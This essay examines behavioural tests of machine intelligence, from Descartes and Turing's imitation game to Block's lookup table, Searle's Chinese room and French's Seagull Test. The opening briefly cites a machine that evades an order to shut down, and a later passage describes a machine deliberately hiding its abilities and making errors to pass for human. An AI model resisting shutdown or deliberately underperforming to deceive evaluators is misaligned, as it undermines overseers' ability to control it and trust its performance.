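# Judging machine intelligence from behaviour, and how the observer's expectations affect the verdict

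## Basic ideas for judging intelligence from behaviour

Judging intelligence from behaviour means deciding whether something is intelligent from what it says and does, without examining how it works inside. People judge each other this way every day. Judging machines this way was long a philosophical exercise, but it is now a practical matter. When a machine proves a theorem, carries on a long conversation or evades an order to shut down, someone has to decide whether this shows intelligence.

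Competent people disagree about whether current AI systems are intelligent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes for large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text, which people can then instruct to converse or act). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes their conclusion that such systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in 2018 that deep learning, the technique behind these models, gave us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". The models of 2018 were far weaker, but TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reprinted the line in 2026 as still true. The two sides disagree about what the word "intelligence"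 covers and how much a performance proves, but neither denies that the machines converse and solve hard problems.

A behavioural criterion is a rule for deciding which observable behaviour counts as showing intelligence, without looking inside the system. To propose a good one, it helps to be clear about what it should detect.

### Intelligence and three things that resemble it

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to understand and solve problems of many kinds, including unfamiliar ones, though no definition is generally accepted. It is different from human-likeness, consciousness and having goals of one's own. Adult humans usually have all four, which is why people confuse them when they talk about machines. A newborn baby is human, wants milk and is, most people think, conscious, but it can solve hardly any problems. A chess program can beat every human player, yet it doesn't resemble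 a person, presumably feels nothing, and has only the aim its programmers gave it.

Of the properties distinct from intelligence, human-likeness is the easiest to mistake for it. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who devised the best-known behavioural criterion, raised this difficulty as an objection to his own proposal. He asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) observed that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, though nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine built to pass for a man must hide some of its strengths, and Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample exchanges, the hidden party takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764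 and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not mention the error, so it may have been a joke or a slip. Chen and colleagues also separate human-likeness from intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they hold that many qualities we associate with human cognition are not essential to general intelligence.

A system is conscious if there is any experience behind its behaviour. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that anyone who applied this demand consistently would have to doubt other people's minds too. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think we must solve the mystery before we can say whether a machine thinks. Researchers who study machine consciousness today mostly look for different evidence. According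 to NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others proposed checking AI systems against indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness, rather than judging them by how human their replies sound.

A machine can be resourceful without having goals of its own. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and he expected them soon to modify their own programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. That purpose could still be someone else's. A goal is a machine's own, in the sense that worries people, if the machine would pursue it unasked or even against instructions. An alarming act tends to suggest both such a goal and great cleverness,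 but an observer needs separate evidence for each.

### Descartes's two tests

In 1637, when the most advanced machines were clocks and moving statues, Descartes proposed two behavioural tests in *Discourse on the method*. He regarded the human body as a machine made by God, and animals as entirely mechanical. He thought that we could not tell a mechanical ape with the right organs from a real one, but that the two tests would always expose a mechanical human, however well it copied our looks and movements.

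Descartes's first test, of language, is whether a machine can rearrange its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says in its presence. Even the dullest human being can do this, but Descartes could not imagine a machine doing it. He could easily imagine one that utters words to fit what someone does to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out in pain when you touch it in another. His second test is of range. He thought a machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that it did not act from knowledge.

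Descartes argued that no machine could pass for human. He held that reason is a "universal instrument", available on every occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. A machine that could act well in all the situations of life would therefore need a separate arrangement of parts for each one, and there are far too many situations for that. He called this "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for all practical purposes.

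Descartes also applied the tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not speak in a way that shows they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs, so animals' lack of speech cannot come from a lack of organs. He admitted that some animals outdo us at particular tasks, but he took this as a sign that they have no reason at all, since a creature that surpassed us by reasoning would surpass us in everything. A clock, which has no reason, also tells the time better than we can. His argument is a useful warning against being impressed by a single feat, but it goes too far, because human experts are often brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another, and we do not conclude that they have no reason.

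The argument about numbers depends on the premise that every action needs its own piece of machinery, and Turing's work removed that premise. (He may have had Descartes in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports archival evidence that he knew of the language test when he wrote his paper.) A digital computer keeps the same parts between tasks and changes only its stored instructions. Given enough memory and speed, one such machine can do the work of any other. For Turing, the complaint that machines lack variety in their behaviour therefore amounted to a complaint that they lack storage. The computer running at Manchester in 1950 already had about 2^165,000 possible states, a number with about fifty thousand digits. Descartes's tests can still be used, but his argument no longer guarantees that machines will fail them.

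### The rules of the imitation game

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. The first version has three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and a third person (C) sits in another. C knows the other two only as X and Y and must work out which is the woman by asking them questions. The man tries to mislead C. If asked about his hair, for example, he may say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, because the man can type the same thing.

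Turing wanted the players to send their answers by teleprinter, so that the interrogator, C, could not judge them by their voices. When a machine plays, the same arrangement hides its appearance. Turing saw no point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. C may raise any subject, from poetry to chess, but cannot demand a practical demonstration.

Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether C would decide wrongly as often as before. C is the judge (Turing wrote "interrogator"), and the hidden parties are the witnesses. This is a three-party test because the judge compares a human and a machine side by side.

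Read literally, the rules might require the machine to imitate a woman, and some scholars take them that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence strongly favours the usual reading, in which the machine pretends to be a human being of either sex. Later in the same paper Turing has a man play B, which would make little sense if the contest were still about passing for a woman. He also described a two-party version in a 1952 radio broadcast. Proudfoot (2024) explains in *The Turing Test* that each member of a jury in this version questions a single hidden witness, human or machine. Turing noticed that this version had a weakness, because jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time.

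Turing predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would have computers playing the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. That would mean machines fooled judges in at least three games out of ten, though judges might still do better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. He expected the computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

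Nobody had managed it by 2000. Judges could identify the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the game, by asking fairly simple questions. Programs have since fooled judges much more often. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes Chen and colleagues' report that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time in March 2025.

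The 70% and the five minutes come from Turing's prediction about the state of engineering at the end of the twentieth century. He set no duration or number of games for the test itself, and his only standard was a comparison with the original game. If men fooled the judge in, say, 40% of games, the machine would have to do so about as often. People often treat the two figures as the test's pass mark, and some announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed when it fooled 33% of the judges at a competition in 2014.

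### Defining intelligence and finding evidence for it

If a machine does well in the game, its success could be what we mean by intelligence, or it could be evidence of intelligence. A body temperature of 39 degrees is a fever by definition, and it is also evidence of an infection. A doctor who has read the thermometer correctly cannot later discover that the patient had no fever, but she can discover that there is no infection.

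If certain behaviour defines intelligence, then a machine that behaves that way is intelligent, whatever we later learn about its workings, and a machine that does not is not intelligent. If the behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, either verdict could be wrong. A good performance makes intelligence more likely, by a little or a lot, and later findings can strengthen that evidence or discredit it.

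Commentators have often called the imitation game a definition of thinking. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot cites Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, as one of them, and replies that Turing said in the 1952 broadcast, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." Turing also allowed that an intelligent machine might do badly in the game, which would be a contradiction if the game were a definition. The philosopher James Moor instead reads the game as a way of collecting evidence, so a machine that succeeded early could still be judged unintelligent if it did badly in later games. Proudfoot rejects this reading too, partly because Turing once called intelligence an "emotional concept".

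The evidential approach is much easier to use for judging a particular machine. Unlike a definition, it allows for luck. A weak program may get through one short conversation by luck, but its chance of doing so repeatedly, with different and more skilful judges, soon becomes tiny. The evidential approach also allows verdicts to come in degrees.

### How much a piece of behaviour should count

The likelihood ratio is a measure of how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observation is worthless as evidence, however striking it may be. To use the ratio, take the odds you gave the hypothesis beforehand and multiply:

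new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine is intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The machine recites a Shakespeare sonnet without a mistake. An intelligent machine would do this 90% of the time, but so would an unintelligent one, since it could play a recording. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change and the observer should stay at 20%.

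Next the observer questions the machine about the poem, as an examiner would question a student suspected of memorising it without understanding it. Turing imagined such an examination, in which the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and then points out that Christmas is a winter's day too. Suppose an intelligent machine would answer well 80% of the time and an unintelligent one 10% of the time. The ratio for good answers is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 2 to 1, so the probability of intelligence rises from 20% to about 67%. Bad answers would have had a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and would have lowered the probability to about 5%.

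A sceptic who began at 1% could accept all of these figures and still end at only about 7% after the good answers. Two people can therefore agree about the weight of the evidence and still disagree about whether the machine is intelligent. If the machine then does equally well on a second sonnet, the observer can multiply by 8 again only if a second success would be as surprising as the first from an unintelligent machine. In that case, the first observer would reach 94%. But a machine with a large stock of prepared remarks about English poetry would get through both examinations, and the second would then add very little evidence.

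Most of the difficulty lies in estimating how often an unintelligent machine would do the same thing. This requires knowing what unintelligent machines can do, which changes as engineers build new ones. The estimate also depends on how the particular machine was built and trained. For example, a correct answer to a famous exam problem is weaker evidence of intelligence if the machine's training text contained the solution.

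Johnson describes the case made by Chen and colleagues as a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence: first adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then scientific breakthroughs that few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues say that the leading language models already meet the first two levels. Relying on many performances rather than one decisive test is sensible, but the levels rank achievements by how hard they are for people, whereas the likelihood ratio depends on how hard they are for a machine without intelligence. The two often differ. For example, a pocket calculator instantly does sums that hardly anyone can do in their head.

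## What passing or failing a behavioural test would prove

The claim that passing a behavioural test proves a machine is intelligent is separate from the claim that failing proves it isn't. In his introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland illustrates the difference with breathing. Breathing without help is sufficient for being alive, because anyone who does it is alive, but it is not necessary, since a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Copeland concludes that success in the imitation game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether it is sufficient.

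### The behaviourist reading

On the behaviourist reading of Turing's test, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a view of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that when we judge a performance to be intelligent, we are asking about the performer's capacities, skills and habits, not about causes.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against judging intelligence by behaviour alone, but it begins with a story in favour of doing so. We meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists from both planets find that the mechanisms behind Martian behaviour are very different from ours. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians were not intelligent.

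Before attacking behaviourism, Block improved its definition of intelligence. The crudest version defines being intelligent as passing the test. This makes the test infallible, so nobody could even ask whether a machine had failed because of a broken keyboard. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass solves this problem, because a single result can then mislead. But the definition still depends on the judges, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or gullibly accept a mindless one. Block therefore dropped the judges and supposed, for the sake of argument, that we can say without them which replies are sensible. Finally, he replaced the disposition with a capacity, because someone who is paralysed or playing dumb is intelligent but not disposed to reply sensibly. The resulting definition is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity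 to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

This version escapes the usual objections to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it, and other philosophers described people who perfectly pretend to be in pain. Pain and pain behaviour can therefore each occur without the other. An intelligent being can likewise pretend to be stupid, but it is hard to see how a stupid one could pretend to be intelligent in every possible conversation, because pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. Block replied by describing a machine that could pass as intelligent in all those conversations without having any intelligence.

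### The lookup-table machine

Copeland quotes a 1956 passage in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, objected to what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking. They pointed out that someone could in principle design a machine with a stored response to every possible input, counting everything said earlier as part of the input. The machine would satisfy the definition, but it would merely look up each reply in a "dictionary", which does not fit our usual idea of thinking.

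Block described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers consider every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they base them on what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, might say. They store these strings in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

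Block also described a smaller version, in which the programmers choose just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The possible conversations then form a tree that branches wherever the judge speaks, and the machine only has to follow the branch the judge has chosen.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the repaired definition, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand for that exact point in the conversation. But a machine given general methods for learning and solving problems could produce answers that none of its designers had thought of. Block would count that machine's intelligence as its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped to produce it.

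Block argued that adding a condition about what happens inside a machine does not change the meaning of "intelligent". He gave the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply back to the first, and so on. He seems to be a genius until we learn how he does it. We then stop admiring his chess without changing what we mean by intelligence, because our ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances.

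Block called his conclusion psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of information processing that produces it. This is consistent with his verdict on the Martians, because it rules out one way of producing replies without requiring everyone to produce them as we do. Block admitted that he could not say exactly what the machine's processing lacks, beyond a certain "richness". He did not think he had to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one.

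### How large the table would be

The lookup-table machine would need an absurd amount of storage. Suppose that the judge uses only 1,000 different words and that every message is 20 words long. There are 1,000 choices for each of the 20 places, so the number of possible messages is

1,000^20 = (10^3)^20 = 10^60.

If the judge sends five messages in a row, the number of possible conversations is

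(10^60)^5 = 10^300.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would fill 10^220 universes. The machine's replies do not add to the number of conversations, because it needs only one reply at each point.

Most of these messages are nonsense. The machine must respond sensibly to them too, since a judge is free to type nonsense, but excluding them would keep the number of possible conversations below the number of atoms in the universe only for very short tests. Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. Five such sentences give 10^75 possible conversations, which is still fewer than the number of atoms, but six give 10^90. For an hour's test with about 100 sentences, Block calculated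 10^1500.

More realistic assumptions make the problem worse. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the judge up to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of the 10,000 most common words. He estimated about 10^367 possible messages. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than anything physicists can measure, so a lookup table would not fit in the universe even if it held only the replies to the judge's opening remark.

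The machine is logically possible, since its description contains no contradiction, but it could not exist in the actual world. Copeland argues that it therefore does not count against Turing's test. A definition has to hold in every possible world. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, there can't be a world where some such men are not bachelors. But Turing never offered a definition, and a practical test only has to work in the actual world. Turing seems to have thought that practical limits mattered. In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine for the Manchester computer that analysed every possible game of chess, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years for the result. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor".

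Block holds that his conclusion survives, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Philosophers offered the capacity to reply sensibly as an analysis of the concept of intelligence, not as an experimental finding, and a single possible counterexample refutes an analysis. He also thought that the machine might be possible after all. If matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a human head. And since real people get bored and lose track of the conversation, a much smaller set of trees, combined with some conversational tricks, might do as well as most of them. McDermott rejects this last suggestion because nobody has shown how a few tricks could shrink the table to a manageable size. He thinks that anyone who claims to have a nearly exhaustive program should have to produce it.

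Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the amendment is a condition on how the system works inside. He was right, but the amendment is still useful to a tester. Someone who knows that a machine fits into a building can tell without opening it that it isn't consulting a complete table. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek made a related proposal, to require that a program be of reasonable size. It could then converse well only by compressing what it knows about the world.

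Some critics go further and reject Block's verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. McDermott asks us to suppose that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Another program could in principle convert it into a table that gives the same replies for an hour. If we would have credited the original program with thoughts, it is not obvious why the converted one should have none. McDermott thinks people find the machine stupid because they look at the small search routine and forget about the enormous table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes, in which case the example would not refute behaviourism.

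These replies make Block's refutation less certain, though most readers share his intuition that the lookup-table machine has the intelligence of a toaster. The dispute hardly affects judgements of real machines. Block's machine is a good reason not to define intelligence as good conversation, but it gives little reason to suspect that a particular computer has held a long conversation by looking up stored replies.

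### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published a different objection, which can't be answered by pointing to the size of the universe. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him strings of symbols. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook and passes back the strings it lists in reply. Unknown to him, the strings he receives are questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program would also only manipulate symbols according to their shapes, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

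Searle's target was a position he called "strong AI". Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle* lists its three supposed claims: the mind is a computer program, the brain is irrelevant, and the Turing test is decisive. Searle's Chinese room is meant to refute them together. If a program can pass the test in Chinese without understanding Chinese, then neither running the right program nor passing the test is enough for understanding.

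The rulebook could contain any program, not just a lookup table, including one small enough for a real computer. The story is unrealistic because the man could never work fast enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's estimate for someone carrying out such a program by hand, using a library that holds as much information as a brain. To find things as quickly as we remember them, this person would need the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants. But a computer could do the same steps quickly, and Searle sees no reason why speed should produce understanding.

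The most common response is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and the symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Similarly, no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two sets of thoughts, and that the English-speaking man would know nothing of the other set. This sounds bizarre, but memorising a program that can pass for human also sounds bizarre.

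According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the things its symbols stand for. A robot that could see, handle and name a hamburger might know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle objected that a camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man would still process them without understanding them. Harnad agrees with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for a mind, but thinks that abilities such as seeing and handling objects ground the use of words. He therefore proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in what it does as well as in what it writes.

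Supporters of the brain simulator reply imagine a program that reproduces, neuron by neuron, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They ask why the simulation wouldn't understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves, and he still found no understanding. Block described a similar case, a robot whose head contains a tiny man with a manual of your psychology, written in Chinese. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the man works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. But Block only partly agreed with Searle. He thought that some systems of this kind are intelligent, depending on whether their states cause one another in the way that our mental states do.

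The other minds reply, which resembles Turing's answer to Jefferson, is that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should also credit a machine that behaves the same way. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

Much of this argument depends on people's intuitions about strange cases, which can change with their viewpoint. William Lycan made this objection to one of Block's earlier examples. If you were the size of a molecule and stood inside a person's brain, you would see only other molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. The man in the room sees the symbols from similarly close up, so his failure to find any understanding there is weak evidence that there is none.

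What a pass proves also depends on what the test is meant to detect. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to solve problems could call Searle's Chinese room intelligent, because it answers unfamiliar questions correctly, and still agree with him that it understands nothing. If intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense, his argument is a more serious threat to the test than the lookup table, because it applies to computers that people can build. But it gives testers no way to find out which systems understand, since the room and a real Chinese speaker would answer equally well.

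### A pass as evidence that something could overturn

In 1976, Moor proposed the inductive reading, on which the game is a way to collect evidence. Proudfoot explains that success is then evidence that the machine imitates, or on some accounts duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. She contrasts this with a response-dependence reading, on which a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. Moor gives the example of a machine that passes and is then found to have been remotely controlled by a human, which would overturn the evidence. Repeating the test guards against a lucky pass, but it would not have exposed this fraud because the operator would have kept giving intelligent answers. Testers therefore have to rule out hidden help by other means.

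*A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2015) gives a short proof that no finite number of questions could make the verdict certain. Suppose a sealed machine is meant to identify whether any given number is prime. An observer asks as many questions as she likes, receives correct answers and declares that the machine can do it. A second machine could give the same answers to those questions but be wrong about one number she did not ask about. Since she hears the same answers, she will ask the same questions and reach the same verdict, which this time is false. She could avoid this mistake by rejecting every machine, but then she would be wrong about the ones that work.

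The proof applies to every skill with infinitely many possible questions, yet examiners can still find out which students know their subject. Maguire and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be decided in practice but can be tested with high confidence. Students can't easily pass a good test without mastering the subject. They must not see the questions in advance. The questions should come from many parts of the subject, and the answers should build on each other so that no single trick produces them all.

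In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett defended Turing's test as a "quick probe", a short test so demanding that passing it is good evidence of many things that weren't tested. He compared it to an invented test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly has much else. Dennett thought that unrestricted conversation was an equally good probe, and that nothing could win the imitation game fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

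Turing's sonnet examination shows why he might think so. After the remarks about winter's days, the examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick reminds the witness of Christmas, and suggests that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. To reply well, the witness has to know something about Dickens, recognise that a typical winter's day is not like Christmas, and notice that the examiner may be joking. It must combine all this at once, in a conversation that could have gone in many other directions.

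A quick probe is reliable only if nobody prepares specially for it. A small town could pass Dennett's test for a great city by importing an orchestra, a painting, two teams and a chef, provided it knew what the visitor would ask for and when. Programmers who set out to win imitation games can also prepare, since they know that a judge will try to tell their program from a person. But they do not know what the judge will ask, so the probe remains mostly reliable when judges are skilful and have plenty of time, and becomes much less reliable when they make small talk for five minutes.

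A complete lookup table would be too large to build, but that rules out only one unintelligent way of passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the laws of physics may allow other ways of merely simulating intelligence. To work out the likelihood ratio, we still have to estimate how often unintelligent machines would pass by one of these other methods. Dennett thought that this would practically never happen in a proper test. Language models have now passed for human in large numbers of short games, so either they are intelligent or such games are less demanding than he supposed the full test to be, and the games alone do not show which.

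### Whether an intelligent machine has to pass

Even if every machine that passes the test is intelligent, some intelligent machines might fail it. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepts that a pass would be sufficient for intelligence, but argues that the test is far too hard, and hard in the wrong way.

In "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test", Robert French describes a large Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up for a long time, because clouds and balloons do. Having wings and feathers isn't enough either, because penguins have both and can't fly. The philosophers give up on definitions and adopt the Seagull Test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the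 other a supposed flying machine, and may carry out any experiment they like. The machine passes if they can never tell which is which.

Anything that passes the Seagull Test can certainly fly, but a helicopter, a jet aircraft, a bat or a hummingbird would fail it. Perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. The philosophers admit that failure proves nothing, and that they only wanted a test whose successes they could trust. French argues that such a test is of little use to someone who wants to understand flight or build an aeroplane. He thinks the Turing test has the same limitation, because it detects only intelligence as human beings practise it.

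French argued that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass the test. A judge could ask questions he called subcognitive, whose answers depend on associations we are not aware of. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". The judge could measure such effects in a group of people the day before the test, then see which witness shows a similar pattern. If that seems unfair, she could instead ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. Most people find "Flugblogs" a terrible name for a cereal but "Flugly" rather sweet for a bear, perhaps because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly". No dictionary contains this information, and French thought that programmers could never supply it all by hand and that a machine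 could acquire it only by living as we do. He also argued that banning such questions would not save the test, because any broad conversation depends on the same associations.

*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) disputed French's claim that only a being with our experience of the world could pass the Turing test. Turney's simple algorithm had no body or experience of the world, but it answered questions of French's kind using statistics from a large collection of text. People leave traces of their associations in what they write, and French had not allowed for a machine that could learn those associations from text. Today's language models learn from far more text, and judges often take them for human even though they lack our physical experience. This counts against French's claim, at least for short tests, but it does not show that the models would pass if a judge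 used French's questionnaires and reaction times.

The seagull story illustrates how an intelligent machine could fail the test. Turing's example is a machine that gives itself away by calculating too well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would fail as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. People sometimes call the test chauvinistic for these reasons, but according to the encyclopedia, Turing never claimed that everything intelligent must pass.

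Failure can still be evidence, and its weight depends on how likely an intelligent machine of the same kind would be to fail. Take a machine built to prove theorems and not trained to pass for a person. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges would identify it as a machine in 95% of games if it were intelligent and in 99% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, so an observer who began by thinking it 50% likely to be intelligent should move only to 49%. Now take a machine carefully trained for the game. Suppose judges would identify it in 30% of games if it were intelligent and in 90% if it weren't. The ratio is then 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33, and the observer should drop from 50% to 25%.

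French also complained that the test treats intelligence as all or nothing, although we ordinarily think that dogs are more intelligent than sparrows, and sparrows more intelligent than spiders. Proudfoot replies that the test can be made easier or harder by changing the human the machine competes against. It might compete against a young child before an adult, for instance. The test would then have degrees, but it would still measure resemblance to people, so a sparrow would score nothing at any level.

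Testing for a mind is different from testing for a mind like ours, or like-mindedness. A cat is intelligent in some sense, but nobody would expect it to hold a conversation. A test based on conversation is appropriate for finding out whether a machine can think the kinds of thoughts we think, and its bias towards human beings is no defect for that purpose. The bias is serious if we want to know whether the machine can solve problems in some way of its own. Proudfoot asks whether "thinking" names something that insects and people share, or whether human thought is the standard for the word, as the original metre stick in Paris was for "metre". People who answer this question differently may disagree about a test result even when they agree about everything the machine did.

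French did not think anyone could fix the imitation game to measure intelligence in general. He recommended studying particular abilities instead, such as categorizing things, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings.

| Reading or argument | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist, crude form | The machine is intelligent by definition | The machine is not intelligent |
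| Behaviourist, as Block repaired it | The machine probably has the capacity that intelligence consists in | Perhaps only that it did not use the capacity |
| Block's psychologism | Good behaviour, which is intelligent only if the right kind of process produced it | Nothing certain |
| Searle's Chinese room | Skilful handling of symbols, with or without understanding | Nothing certain |
| Inductive | Strong evidence of intelligence, which later findings could overturn | Weak or strong evidence against it, depending on the machine |
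| French's argument | Intelligence of the human kind | Nothing about intelligence in general |

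## Whether being intelligent depends on seeming intelligent to an observer

On the behaviourist and inductive readings of Turing's test, the machine either has the right capacities or inner processes or lacks them, and the judge helps us find out which. On a third reading, the judge's reaction is part of what makes the machine intelligent, much as people's laughter is part of what makes a joke funny. Diane Proudfoot, the main defender of this reading, relies on two texts by Turing that are much less famous than his 1950 paper.

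### Turing's 1948 report

Turing (1948) called intelligence an "emotional concept" in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The report was not published until 1968, and Proudfoot complains that most writers on Turing's test overlook the report's account of intelligence.

Some people rejected the idea of intelligent machines because they refused to admit that humanity could have rivals in intellectual power, and others because they thought building them was irreverent. Turing called these objections "purely emotional" and thought they did not need refuting. But he also wrote, as *Deceptive Appearances* (Wheeler, 2020) points out, that we can't ignore them completely, because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical".

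In the last section of his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing argued that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see hardly any plan behind it, we are little tempted to think it intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out the rules it follows.

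Turing then described an experiment. Since few people had access to a computer in 1948, he used a "paper machine", a person who follows a program by hand with pencil and paper. In the experiment, A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates the paper machine. Ideally B is both a mathematician and a chess player, so that he can work fairly fast. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, which is in another room, and has to tell which of them he is playing. Turing wrote that C may find this quite difficult. He said he had done a less ideal form of the experiment himself, but he gave no figures. Elsewhere in the report he remarked that a person playing a paper machine feels sure the opponent is "something alive".

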